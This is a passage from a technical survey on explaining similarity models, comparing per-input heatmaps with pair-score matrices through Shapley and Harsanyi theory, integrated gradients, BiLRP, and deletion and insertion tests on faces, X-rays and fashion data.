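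These guarantees don't cover every heatmap. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all positions before it weights a channel, so it can give credit to regions that the model ignores. For example, if a grid has a left and a right cell, each with an activation of 4, and the score depends only on the right cell, the derivatives are 0 and 1. Their average is ½, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 2, when the correct shares are 0 and 4. Hamilton and colleagues built a similarity model that ignores the left half of the image, and Grad-CAM still highlighted that half. They fix this by applying integrated gradients to the cells of the grid, which takes about 100 passes through the network instead of one.

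### The same theory with pairs

The theory extends to pairs, which weakens it as an argument for heatmaps alone. Hamilton and colleagues let parts of both images be players:

$$v_2(S) = y\big(\mathrm{mask}(x,S),\ \mathrm{mask}(x',S)\big)$$

They then use *Harsanyi dividends*. A group's dividend is the part of its score that none of its smaller groups accounts for. In the lamp example, the left lamp has a dividend of 4 and the right lamp has 6. The pair has a dividend of −4, because the two lamps together score only 6. Splitting each dividend equally among the group's members gives back the Shapley values, 4 − 2 = 2 and 6 − 2 = 4.

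For a pair table, we split the dividends of larger groups among the pairs they contain instead. The resulting scores are called *Shapley–Taylor indices*:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}} \frac{d(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

where $d(T)$ is the dividend of group $T$ and the denominator counts the pairs in it. When the digit counter compares "37" with "73" and blanks are the background, a single visible digit scores 0. The two 3s together score 1, and so do the two 7s. No larger group adds anything beyond these matches. The indices therefore give exactly the crosswise matrix that the two heatmaps could not supply.

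For average pooling, the index of patches $p$ and $q$ is $(a_p-b_p)\cdot(a'_q-b'_q)/(PP')$, where $b_p$ is the query's background vector. When the background vectors are zero, this is the patch-to-patch score of Zhu and colleagues.

So the axioms ensure only that heatmaps and pair tables each divide their own kind of credit fairly. They do not favour heatmaps over pair tables. Hamilton and colleagues themselves call the heatmap "only part of the story", and give the example of two photographs of people playing with dogs in different arrangements. They think a good explanation should keep the reasons for the similarity separate.

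Heatmaps take less computation than pair explanations. In the experiments, the sampling methods needed 5,000 model evaluations for a heatmap and 20,000 or 40,000 for a pair explanation. The pair figures already reflect the new method for estimating pair indices, which often needs about a tenth of the evaluations that earlier sampling required.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The most common test of a heatmap removes the pixels ranked highest and checks whether the model's score falls. Hu and colleagues adapted this *deletion test* from classifiers to image retrieval. They turn the retrieved image's pixels grey, starting with those ranked most important, and record the image's cosine similarity to the query at each step. They then measure the area under the similarity curve, where lower is better.

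Suppose an image has four regions and a similarity of 0.8. If removing the regions one at a time in the order given by one map lowers the similarity to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area under the curve is 0.25. If another map's order gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.475. The first map was better at finding the regions that the score depends on.

The *insertion test* instead starts with a blurred image and restores the sharp pixels, again starting with the most important. With a good map, the similarity rises quickly, so a larger area under the similarity curve is better.

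Both tests measure how well a map finds important regions, not what those regions matched. If the digit counter's query is "37", covering the digits of the result one by one lowers the score from 2 to 1 to 0, whether the result is "37" or "73". An explanation that wrongly paired the 3 with the 7 would get the same deletion score as the correct one.

Hamilton and colleagues used a shorter version, in which they blurred the top 30% of pixels and measured how far the cosine similarity fell. They tested four image networks on photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection with outlined objects, and paired each photograph with another containing an object of the same class. Partition SHAP produced the largest fall on every network, though it tied with Kernel SHAP on one. Its falls ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for Grad-CAM. The gap was wider on bird photographs with a network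 trained by metric learning, where the fall was 0.49 for Partition SHAP and 0.14 for Grad-CAM.

The researchers also checked whether each map's entries added up to the change in score the map was meant to explain. On the Pascal photographs, the average discrepancy was 0.00 for Kernel SHAP and between 0.46 and 14.9 for Grad-CAM. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so with discrepancies this large, Grad-CAM's entries can rank regions but do not measure each region's share of the change. The researchers tested the pair explanations differently, and those results are not comparable with these.

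### Covering one image or both

In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues generally got better heatmaps by covering parts of only one image in a pair than by covering parts of both. The advantage varied between their two datasets, fashion products from Polyvore Outfits and animal photographs from Animals with Attributes 2. The fashion model scored how well two items go together, while the animal model scored whether two photographs showed the same type of animal. Each dataset supplied 20,000 test pairs, half of them labelled as similar.

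They tried three methods both ways. A sliding window covers one region after another, RISE covers random sets of regions, and Mask uses gradients to learn a small set of important pixels. The table lists the areas as percentages.

| Method and dataset | Insertion, partner intact | Insertion, both covered | Deletion, partner intact | Deletion, both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, fashion | 57.1 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
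| Mask, fashion | 56.1 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| RISE, fashion | 61.2 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| Sliding window, animals | 76.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Mask, animals | 72.4 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| RISE, animals | 77.8 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 73.8 |

On the fashion products, leaving the partner intact was better in all six comparisons, by up to 3.8 points. On the animals, covering both images was better in four of six, by at most 1.1 points, so the overall advantage of leaving the partner intact comes from the fashion data. The button problem may partly explain this, since two garments can look alike again once the same detail is missing from both.

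The test also favors fixed-partner maps, because Plummer and colleagues inserted and deleted pixels in only one image of each pair and left the other intact, as it is when those maps are made. A map made by covering both images includes joint effects that don't occur in this test. The results support fixing the partner as an adequate way to make a heatmap with little compute, but they don't show that the joint effects are unimportant.

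### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Hu and colleagues trained one network to retrieve chest X-rays of the same class (normal, pneumonia or COVID-19) and another to do the same for three kinds of skin lesion. They compared three types of heatmap. They made occlusion maps by sliding a small box across the retrieved image, attention maps by using gradients of a loss on triplets, and activation maps by comparing the vectors in the last grid. As a control, they made the same types of map from networks with random weights.

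| Dataset and map | Insertion | Insertion, random weights | Deletion | Deletion, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, occlusion | 83.2 | 78.0 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| X-rays, attention | 85.4 | 79.2 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| X-rays, activation | 85.5 | 79.1 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| Skin, occlusion | 75.8 | 71.0 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Skin, attention | 75.1 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| Skin, activation | 75.2 | 72.1 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

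The maps from the trained networks did better in every row, so they reflect what the networks learned. The margins are modest, at 5 to 7 points for the X-rays and 2 to 5 for the skin lesions. An insertion score of 85 is only 6 points above the 79 that a map from an untrained network gets. No type of map was best throughout. Occlusion had the best deletion score on X-rays and the worst on skin lesions, and the reverse was true for insertion.

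For X-rays, the bright spots tended to fall on the lungs when the network retrieved an image of the right class, and to shift towards the shoulder blades or the heart when it retrieved the wrong one. A doctor could use that shift as a warning without any pair table, although Hu and colleagues also report many counterexamples.

Heatmaps are less helpful for the skin lesions, where they always seemed to highlight the lesion, whether or not the retrieved image belonged to the right class. If the network matches a melanoma with a harmless mole, a bright spot on each lesion shows that the network relied on a relevant area, but not why it matched them. A pair table might connect one lesion's border with the other's, but it might also connect the two lesions without showing which features matched.

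Heatmaps are also easy to average. Hu and colleagues compared each image with itself, averaged the maps within each class and subtracted one class average from another. The COVID-19 average differed from the others near the edges because those patients' X-rays were, on average, more zoomed in. Zoom has nothing to do with the disease, so the comparison helped reveal a property of the dataset that a doctor should know about.

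### Faces

A face-verification system accepts or rejects a pair of faces, and a person refused at a gate may want to know what differed. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024), Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi therefore ask for two kinds of heatmap, one that shows the similar regions of each face when the system accepts a pair and one that shows the dissimilar regions when it rejects a pair.

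Their method, CorrRISE, makes 500 random masks, each with ten small patches of varying brightness. For each mask, it multiplies one face by the mask, leaves the other face intact and records the cosine similarity. It then computes, for each pixel, the correlation between the mask's value there and the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation count as similar, because the score tends to be higher when they are visible, and pixels with a negative correlation count as dissimilar. The method then does the same for the other face. Lu and colleagues avoid masking both faces at once because the system may accept two unrelated faces as a match when both have the same mask.

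Their deletion test measures how quickly verification accuracy, rather than the similarity score, falls as the important pixels are removed. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face dataset, CorrRISE scored 23.3 for deletion and 85.7 for insertion. MinPlus, an earlier method for faces, scored 30.0 and 85.2, and an adapted Grad-CAM scored 50.7 and 65.0. CorrRISE also led on faces in different poses and on partly covered faces, but its insertion lead over MinPlus was small on Labeled Faces in the Wild and on the covered faces. The deletion and insertion scores hardly changed when the researchers applied the method to two other recognition networks.

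These numbers come from matching pairs only, because several rival methods cannot explain a rejection. The evidence for the dissimilarity maps, which are the main novelty, is therefore examples rather than numbers. In some, the maps correctly mark surgical masks and other coverings as dissimilar. In two others, the system wrongly accepted a pair of different people, and the maps show similar noses and mouths with no strongly dissimilar region.

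Heatmaps work better for faces than for most images. Cropping puts the eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same places, so a viewer who sees a bright nose on both faces can usually assume that the model matched one nose to the other. That assumption can still fail, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, where the mouth was bright on only one of two faces.

### Maps from gradients

Covering parts of an image takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, whereas gradients take one or a few. Barkan and colleagues' *GAM* modifies Grad-CAM by multiplying each activation by its own derivative, keeping only positive values, so it preserves the position of the gradient. It also averages the maps of the last two layers, which helps with small objects because the earlier layer has a finer grid.

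Barkan and colleagues compared GAM with Grad-CAM on 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair showing the same class of object. In one test, they multiplied the image by its heatmap, so only the highlighted regions remained, and measured the loss of cosine similarity. GAM lost 0.7% on average, and Grad-CAM lost 3.2%. In another test, they drew a box around the bright region and measured its overlap with the box people had drawn around the object. With a DenseNet network, GAM reached 61% and Grad-CAM 53%. For the smallest tenth of objects, the figures were 36% and 18%. With dot-product scores, Grad-CAM came much closer to GAM.

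The overlap test assumes that the model matched the photographs because of the labelled object. If the model matched two photographs of boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and get a low score.

*Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* applies gradients to triplets to show why the anchor is closer to the related image than to the unrelated one. *Visual Similarity Attention* (2019) describes a closely related method for models trained on pairs, triplets or groups of four. The attention maps in the X-ray study, which come from this approach, did about as well as the other two types. But in Hamilton and colleagues' blurring test, the approach came last on the Pascal photographs, with falls of 0.04 to 0.13. They had rebuilt the method from its published description, which may account for some of the difference.

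Other researchers want a heatmap for a single image, without comparing it to another. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* stores weights during training and averages them over many triplets, because the loss on one triplet usually isn't representative. In its examples, 50 triplets gave more accurate maps than one. Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, also avoids pairs, since an embedding network can run on one image. Barkan and colleagues object that stored weights do not depend on the similarity score, so the maps cannot truly explain it. The objection is sound for a particular comparison, because the map would be the same whatever the other image was. Such a map can still show which parts of an image generally matter to the encoder.

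### Whether people understand the maps

A heatmap may highlight the correct region without showing why two images match. If a necklace matches a ring and nothing else is in the picture, the heatmap highlights the necklace, but the viewer doesn't learn that both are golden. Plummer and colleagues therefore pair the heatmap with an attribute, such as "golden" or "striped". They train a second network to recognise attributes and locate each one in the image. They choose an attribute based on how likely it is to be present, how well its location fits the heatmap, and how much it affects the similarity model in general.

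They tested the choice by swapping the image for similar ones without the attribute. On the fashion products, the similarity fell by 11.8%, compared with 6.3% for a randomly chosen attribute. On the animals, it fell by 24.1%, compared with 8.5%. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) extends the idea with a dictionary of 1,500 concepts that a program extracts without human labels. The method can search for pairs of images that are similar for the same reason as a given pair, whereas pairs with close cosine scores often share only their general appearance.

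Hamilton and colleagues left human judgements out of their tests because people tend to prefer compact or smooth explanations. Plummer and colleagues did use human judgements, but in a task with a correct answer. Their 59 participants saw an image and two candidates and had to guess which candidate the model scored as the better match.

| Explanation shown | Correct, fashion | Correct, animals |
|---|---|---|
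| None | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Random heatmap | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Heatmap | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Attribute | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Heatmap and attribute | 70.0% | 52.5% |

For fashion, the heatmaps made people worse at predicting the model's behavior, yet everyone who saw them called them helpful. For animals, the heatmaps raised accuracy by 11.8 points, but random heatmaps raised it by 8. These results only weakly support the claim that heatmaps are easy to read, at least if reading them means understanding the model. Each of the study's seven versions had its own group of about eight people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. No version showed people a pair table.

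## What is lost when pair scores are summed into one heatmap

The per-input maps for "37" and "73" are incomplete because they do not show which digit matched which. Some papers go further and treat such maps as invalid for similarity models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls integrated gradients "not applicable to dual encoders", models with a separate encoder for each input. Moeller and colleagues write that neither integrated gradients nor Grad-CAM can explain the predictions of such models. If that were right, per-input maps would be wrong as well as incomplete.

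Under the conditions that the pair methods already assume, adding up each row of the pair matrix gives the per-input map, so the map can be wrong only if the matrix is wrong too. This follows from the published formulas, but the derivation below is not from the papers.

### Adding up a row

Take one feature $i$ of the first input and add up its Hessian × Product scores with every feature $i'$ of the second:

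$$\sum_{i'} x_i\,x'_{i'}\sum_m \frac{\partial\phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}} \;=\; x_i\sum_m \frac{\partial\phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big(\sum_{i'} x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial\phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}\Big)$$

The bracket depends only on $x'$. By Euler's theorem, it equals $\phi_m(x')$ if the encoder is positively homogeneous. That leaves

$$x_i\sum_m \phi_m(x')\,\frac{\partial\phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i} \;=\; x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

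which is gradient × input for feature $i$ with $x'$ held fixed. The same steps with the roles swapped show that the columns add up to the map for $x'$.

We can check this with the two-feature encoder from the derivation of Hessian × Product. For $x=(3,1)$ and $x'=(1,2)$, the rows of its pair matrix are (3, 6) and (1, 2), which sum to 9 and 3. We can also compute the heatmap for $x$ directly. The embedding of $x'$ is (0, 3), so the score is 3 times the second coordinate of $\phi(x)$, or $3(x_1+x_2)$. Its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 9 and 3 again.

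The equality does not hold when the encoder has biases. Suppose an encoder has one feature and adds 1 to it, so $\phi(x)=x+1$, and both inputs are 2. The similarity score is 3 × 3 = 9. Hessian × Product gives the single feature pair a score of 2 × 2 = 4, but gradient × input gives the feature of $x$ a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The extra 2 is the feature of $x$ multiplied by the bias on the other side, which does not come from any feature of $x'$, so the heatmap here includes a contribution that the pair matrix leaves out.

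**LRP.** BiLRP multiplies the LRP maps of each embedding coordinate and adds up the products. Write $R_{im}$ for the share of coordinate $m$ that LRP assigns to feature $i$ of $x$, and $R'_{i'm}$ for the corresponding share of feature $i'$ of $x'$. A row of the BiLRP matrix then adds up to

$$\sum_{i'}\sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm} \;=\; \sum_m R_{im}\Big(\sum_{i'} R'_{i'm}\Big) \;=\; \sum_m R_{im}\,\phi_m(x')$$

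The last step uses conservation, which makes the shares of coordinate $m$ add up to its value. Ordinary LRP on the finished score gives the same result. It starts coordinate $m$ with $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$ instead of $\phi_m(x)$, and because every layer divides the relevance it receives in fixed proportions, each feature's share is multiplied by $\phi_m(x')$. Both runs must use the same rule in each layer. Eberle and colleagues note that exact conservation also requires a network without biases and rules that lose no relevance.

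**Integrated gradients.** The matrix of integrated Jacobians has the entries $(x_i-r_i)\sum_m J_{mi}J'_{mi'}(x'_{i'}-r'_{i'})$. By completeness, $\sum_{i'}J'_{mi'}(x'_{i'}-r'_{i'})$ equals $\phi_m(x')-\phi_m(r')$. If the reference input embeds to zero, row $i$ adds up to

$$(x_i-r_i)\sum_m J_{mi}\,\phi_m(x') \;=\; (x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,y\big(r+\alpha(x-r),\,x'\big)\,d\alpha$$

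This is integrated gradients on the similarity score with $x'$ held fixed. Möller and colleagues shift all embeddings so that their reference does embed to zero, which makes the equality exact for their adjusted models. They write that such models' predictions "cannot be attributed to individual features", yet adding up the rows of their own matrix attributes the prediction to individual features, and in the same way as integrated gradients. (With any other reference, the row explains the score minus what $x$ would have scored against the reference.)

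So it is too strong to call first-order methods "not applicable." Elsewhere in their paper, Moeller and colleagues write more accurately that these methods can attribute the overall similarity to either the image or the caption but cannot assess the underlying interactions.

### The same rule for other pair scores

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) give a similar rule in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* for any model with one list of features. They treat integrated gradients as an operation that turns a function into a set of new functions, one for each feature, and then apply it again to each new function. This yields a score for every pair of features, and a feature's pair scores add up to its first-order score. To check the rule, they fitted a model to 500 samples from a known formula with eight inputs. They computed the first-order scores directly and by summing each of two versions of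 the pair scores, and all three results were approximately the same.

Butler and colleagues' rule divides the credit differently from a fixed-partner map because it moves all features from their reference values together. For the product of 2 and 3, with zeros as the reference, their formulas give each factor 3, half of the total of 6. If we instead hold one factor fixed while explaining the other, each factor gets all 6. The two fixed-partner maps of a similarity score likewise add up to twice the score, so they are not two parts of a single total.

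Pair scores made by covering parts of the inputs can also be turned into heatmaps. For encoders that end in average pooling, the pair formula of Hamilton and colleagues adds up to their formula for a single patch, provided that the background embeds to zero. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, prove a version for a method that covers image patches and caption tokens at random. They approximate the score of each partly covered input by a sum with one term for every visible token and one for every visible pair, where "token" includes image patches. The heatmap value of token $i$ is then

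$$e_i + p\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}$$

where $e_i$ is the token's own term, $e_{ij}$ is the term for a pair, and $p$ is the probability that a token stays visible. The factor $p$ appears because a pair only counts when its other member is visible. For the digit counter with $p=½$, every digit gets ½, both when "37" meets "37" and when it meets "73".

### How much the two maps leave open

The digit puzzle has a complete solution. Both comparisons give the maps (1, 1) and (1, 1), and any matrix with rows and columns that add up to 1 fits them. All such matrices have the form

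$$\begin{pmatrix}t&1-t\\1-t&t\end{pmatrix}$$

With $t=1$ we get the diagonal matrix of "37" and "37", and with $t=0$ the crosswise matrix of "37" and "73". With $t=½$ every digit matches every other digit weakly, and with $t=3$ the matrix contains 3s and −2s. The score and both maps are the same for every $t$. Someone who has only the maps is therefore missing exactly one number, $t$, which they need to answer the question.

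With larger inputs, the two heatmaps leave far more about the pair scores undetermined. The version of CLIP that Baniecki and colleagues use most divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches, so comparing two images gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 pair scores. The maps supply 49 row sums and 49 column sums, but both sets add up to the same total, so only 97 of these sums are independent, which leaves 2,304 degrees of freedom in the pair scores.

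Any two patches in the first image and any two in the second give four pair scores, which form the corners of a rectangle in the matrix. If we add 1 to two diagonally opposite corners and subtract 1 from the other two, every row and column keeps the same sum, so neither heatmap changes. There are 48 × 48 = 2,304 independent changes of this kind. For an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, which have 5,880 pair scores, there are 5,655.

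Published pair matrices are already partly summed. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixels, so two of them have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues sum the scores within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 256 blocks per image and 65,536 pairs. The resulting table no longer shows which pixel in one block matched which pixel in another. A per-input map is the extreme case of this summing, because it treats the whole second image as a single block.

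### Scores that cancel

Summing also hides matches when a feature has both positive and negative pair scores. Imagine a photograph of a dog and a cat in front of a wall, compared with a caption that names both animals. The scores are invented:

| Region | "dog" | "cat" | Value in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Cat | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog's positive score with its own word and its equal negative score with the other word cancel out, so the heatmap shows zero for the dog, just as it does for the wall, which is unrelated to either word. The zero is correct for the total. With a linear encoder, covering either the dog or the wall would leave the score at 3. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that the model ignored the dog.

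Partial cancellation leaves features visible but can change their ranking. In the earlier comparison of two short texts, "car" and "truck" in the first text each scored 4 with "truck" in the second. With "boat", "car" scored −2 and "truck" scored 1. The summed heatmap values are therefore 2 for "car" and 5 for "truck", which makes "truck" look more than twice as important, although both words matched "truck" in the second text equally well.

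In Moeller and colleagues' test of CLIP, most scores between a phrase and the wrong object were negative, so they could offset positive scores in the sum. The share of negative scores rose to 70.1% after further training on captioned images from the test domain. This suggests that partial cancellation is common, but the figures count only the signs of the scores, not their sizes, so they don't show how often an object vanishes from the map altogether.

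How much the scores cancel also depends on the layer. In Möller and colleagues' text model, far fewer token-pair scores were negative at the output than at layer 11, so much less cancels in the sum. But even before summing, the output scores had lost the negative contribution of "poorly".

### When the maps are enough

Sometimes the two maps determine the whole matrix. If the matrix is an outer product of one list of numbers for each input, its entries follow from its sums:

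$$R_{ii'} = \frac{(\text{sum of row } i)\times(\text{sum of column } i')}{y}$$

as long as the score $y$ is not zero. When the digit counter compares "33" with "33", each 3 on the left matches both 3s on the right. The score is 4 and both maps are (2, 2), so the formula gives 2 × 2 / 4 = 1 for every pair, which is correct. For "37" and "73", it gives 1 × 1 / 2 = ½ for every pair, which is wrong for all four.

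An encoder with only one embedding coordinate always produces an outer product, because its pair matrix is a single table. Each additional coordinate can add another table. Useful encoders have hundreds of coordinates, so their design doesn't guarantee an outer product, and one would have to compute the pair matrix to check.

A single matching pair is the simplest case. "37" against "35" has a score of 1, and both maps are (1, 0). If no pair score is negative, the 3 on the left must have matched the 3 on the right. If negative scores are allowed, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) would produce the same maps.

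If we again assume that no pair score is negative, concentrated maps nearly determine which parts match. Suppose that two hotel photographs have a similarity of 6, and that the lamp has a value of 5 in each map. The other parts of the first photograph contribute only 1 in total, so they can supply at most 1 of the second lamp's 5 points, and at least 4 must come from the first lamp. This is why a viewer can often read a pair of heatmaps correctly when each has one bright spot. The bound would be much weaker if the second map had two equal bright spots, and there is no bound if scores can be negative.

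Summing loses nothing if one of the inputs has only a single feature, because the matrix of pair scores then has one column and is already a heatmap over the other input. This is true whether the scores are positive or negative. Comparing a one-word query with a photograph comes close to this case, although text encoders usually add special tokens to the word.

### Plain gradients show the other input

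The row-sum result applies to gradient × input, not to the gradient alone. The simplest similarity model has no encoder and takes the dot product of the two images' raw pixels, $y=x\cdot x'$. Its derivative with respect to pixel $x_i$ is $x'_i$, so a gradient heatmap for the first image is a copy of the second image, whatever the first image shows.

The three-pixel images $x=(1,0,2)$ and $x'=(0,5,1)$ have a dot-product similarity of 2, all of which comes from the third pixel. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $(0,5,1)$, so a gradient heatmap is brightest at the second pixel, which is black in $x$ and contributes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $(0,0,2)$, which correctly assigns all of the similarity to the third pixel.

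The digit counter has the same problem. It scores "37" against "48" as 0, but at both positions in the left string, the gradient is 1 for the features that stand for a 4 and an 8, neither of which is in that string. If we add up the absolute gradients at each position, as saliency maps often do for the colour channels of a pixel, the heatmap highlights both digits of "37" although nothing matched.

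In a deep network, the derivatives of the encoder also depend on $x$, so the map is no longer a plain copy. For a positively homogeneous encoder it is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{i'} \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}\,x'_{i'}$$

Each term of the gradient contains the amount of a feature in $x'$ but not the amount of feature $i$ in $x$. The gradient therefore shows which small changes to $x$ would raise the score, and even a faint pixel can rank high. It is misleading as an account of the similarity the model found, because it gives credit to features that are absent from $x$. A heatmap that keeps one input fixed and colours the other by the size of the derivative has this weakness.

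### Getting the pairs back

The full matrix requires a map for each of the $h$ embedding coordinates of both inputs, or about $2h$ backward passes, while an ordinary heatmap takes one. In Eberle and colleagues' experiments with VGG-16, the last feature layer had 512 channels of 4 by 4 cells, or 8,192 numbers, so BiLRP would need 16,384 passes. They added a layer that randomly projects these numbers onto 100 dimensions, which reduced the number of passes to 200. They found the resulting explanations detailed enough, although the projected score is not exactly the original one.

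Integrated Jacobians multiply the computation by the number of steps on the path from the reference to the input. In Möller and colleagues' best text model, 50 steps were enough to explain layer 9 with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002. For earlier layers, the error hadn't started to converge after 2,500 steps, the most the researchers could run, though another model of the same depth reached an error of 0.01 at the input after that many steps. Even at 50 steps, the full matrix for 512 coordinates requires 51,200 backward passes, though software can run many of them together.

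Someone who only wants to know what one region matched can avoid most of this. Let $S$ be the features in the region, such as the pixels of a lamp. The region's share of the embedding is

$$u_S = \sum_{i\in S} x_i\,\frac{\partial \phi(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a directional derivative. It measures how the embedding responds when all the pixels in the region become brighter by the same small percentage and the rest of the picture stays as it is. Software for neural networks can compute it in a single forward sweep, without a separate pass for each coordinate. We then use $u_S$ in place of $\phi(x)$ and draw an ordinary gradient × input map of the other image:

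$$R_{S,i'} = x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x'_{i'}}\big(u_S\cdot\phi(x')\big)$$

The result contains the region's Hessian × Product scores with every feature of $x'$. Computing it takes one directional derivative through the region's own encoder and one backward pass through the other encoder, however many coordinates the embedding has. Integrated Jacobians require both computations at every step.

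In the two-feature example with $x=(3,1)$ and $x'=(1,2)$, the shares of features 1 and 2 of $x$ are (3, 3) and (−1, 1), which add up to its embedding (2, 4). The first coordinate of the embedding of $x'$ is zero, so only the second entry of each share affects the similarity score. The maps over $x'$ are (3, 6) for feature 1 of $x$ and (1, 2) for feature 2, which are the two rows of the pair matrix.

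The shares also make it possible to compute a full table of patch-pair scores with less computation. The score for patch $P$ of one image and patch $Q$ of the other is the dot product of their shares, $u_P\cdot u'_Q$. For two images of 49 patches each, this takes 98 directional derivatives, compared with 1,024 backward passes for single coordinates when the embedding has 512 coordinates. The backward passes are better only when the embedding has fewer coordinates than each image has patches, or when the table must show individual pixels.

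A viewer might instead cover everything except the lamp and redraw the other photograph's heatmap. This needs no new method, and for a linear encoder it gives the same scores. For a deep encoder, it changes the comparison we want to explain. Take the two-feature encoder with $x=(3,1)$ and $x'=(2,1)$, where the pair matrix has 12 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Feature 2 of $x$ therefore scores 0 with feature 1 of $x'$ and 2 with feature 2. If we cover feature 1 of $x$, the input becomes (0, 1), and the rectifier switches off the first coordinate, which had been active. The new map of $x'$ is (2, 1), so the score for feature 1 has risen from 0 to 2 and the score for feature 2 has fallen from 2 to 1.

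Covering the surroundings also removes context. In "the coffee was not good", the word "good" on its own matches praise, but after "not" it may match a complaint. A directional derivative leaves the sentence intact and measures the word's contribution within it. Baniecki and colleagues warn that inputs with many covered tokens no longer resemble the model's training data, because the images become unrecognisable and the captions ambiguous. However, covering records the model's actual output for an input, while a derivative describes only very small changes. Covering the rest is the right experiment for finding out what the lamp would match by itself.

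To get pair scores with less of this distortion, Baniecki and colleagues can set $p$ high, so that most tokens stay visible, and infer the scores from many partly covered inputs. This takes far more computation than a region's map. An input with 196 image patches and 30 caption tokens has 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 connect a patch with a token. In the main experiments, the method used about 2.1 million similarity scores for each explanation. Because the two encoders work independently, every covered image can be combined with every covered caption, so about 1,450 versions of each are enough to produce that many scores. This shortcut reduced the time spent running the model by a factor of more than 20, and the total time by a factor of about 5. Baniecki and colleagues put the time for an ordinary heatmap at about one second. Once the pair scores exist, a user can select any token and see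 a heatmap of its matches alone, without running the model again.

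## How cosine, distance and the reference input change the heatmap

The rows of a pair matrix add up to the per-input map when the score is a dot product and the reference input embeds to zero. Many similarity models meet neither condition, because they score pairs by cosine or distance and their reference input, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens, usually has a nonzero embedding. These differences change what a heatmap shows. They also cast doubt on the claim by Opitz and colleagues that a similarity score does not depend on individual features, since they assume that the score consists only of interactions.

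### Cosine similarity

The results on cosine and distance below follow from the definitions of the scores and are not from the papers. Write $u$ and $v$ for the two embeddings and $c$ for their cosine similarity. The derivative of $c$ with respect to the first embedding is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{v}{\|v\|} - c\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

If the embeddings point the same way, $c$ is 1 and the two terms in the bracket cancel. The derivative is then zero in every direction, because the cosine is at its maximum. The plain gradient, gradient × input and Grad-CAM all multiply by this derivative, so all three return a blank map. This happens, for example, when a photograph is compared with an exact copy of itself, even though the pair gets the highest possible score.

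The map fades well before that point because the bracket has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which falls from 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. A viewer won't notice the fading if the software stretches every heatmap to the full colour range.

A positively homogeneous encoder adds a second problem. If we brighten an image by 1%, its embedding gets 1% longer but keeps its direction, so the cosine stays the same. The entries of gradient × input sum to the rate at which the cosine changes under this brightening, so they sum to zero for every pair of images, however similar the images are.

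For example, suppose an encoder averages patch vectors, and the patches are the features. An image with the patches (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the embedding (1, 1). Its cosine similarity to an image with the embedding (1, 0) is 0.71.

| Patch | Gradient × input on cosine | Dot product with lengths held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +0.35 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.35 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.71 |

The right column holds the lengths of both embeddings constant, as Stylianou and colleagues do in their formula for average pooling, and its numbers sum to the score. The left column lets the length of the first embedding change. Strengthening the second patch would turn that embedding away from (1, 0), so the patch gets a negative number in the left column.

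The left column is the right column minus $c$ times the patch's share of its own embedding's squared length. Each patch supplies half of that length here, so we subtract 0.71 × ½ ≈ 0.35 from each. When the cosine is positive, a patch's number in the left column is positive only if its share of the dot product is larger than its share of the squared length.

The two maps can rank the patches differently. For example, if the patches are (4, 4) and (2, 0) and the reference is again (1, 0), the embedding is (3, 2) and the cosine is 0.83. Holding lengths fixed gives the patches 0.55 and 0.28. Gradient × input on the cosine gives them −0.09 and +0.09, although the first patch contributes two thirds of the dot product.

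Replacing the first patch with zeros raises the cosine to 1, and replacing the second lowers it to 0.71. A deletion test that records cosine similarity, like the one Hu and colleagues used, would therefore score the second map higher. But the first map is better for showing where the dot product comes from. Both maps are valid, so anyone publishing a heatmap for a cosine model needs to state how it treats the lengths.

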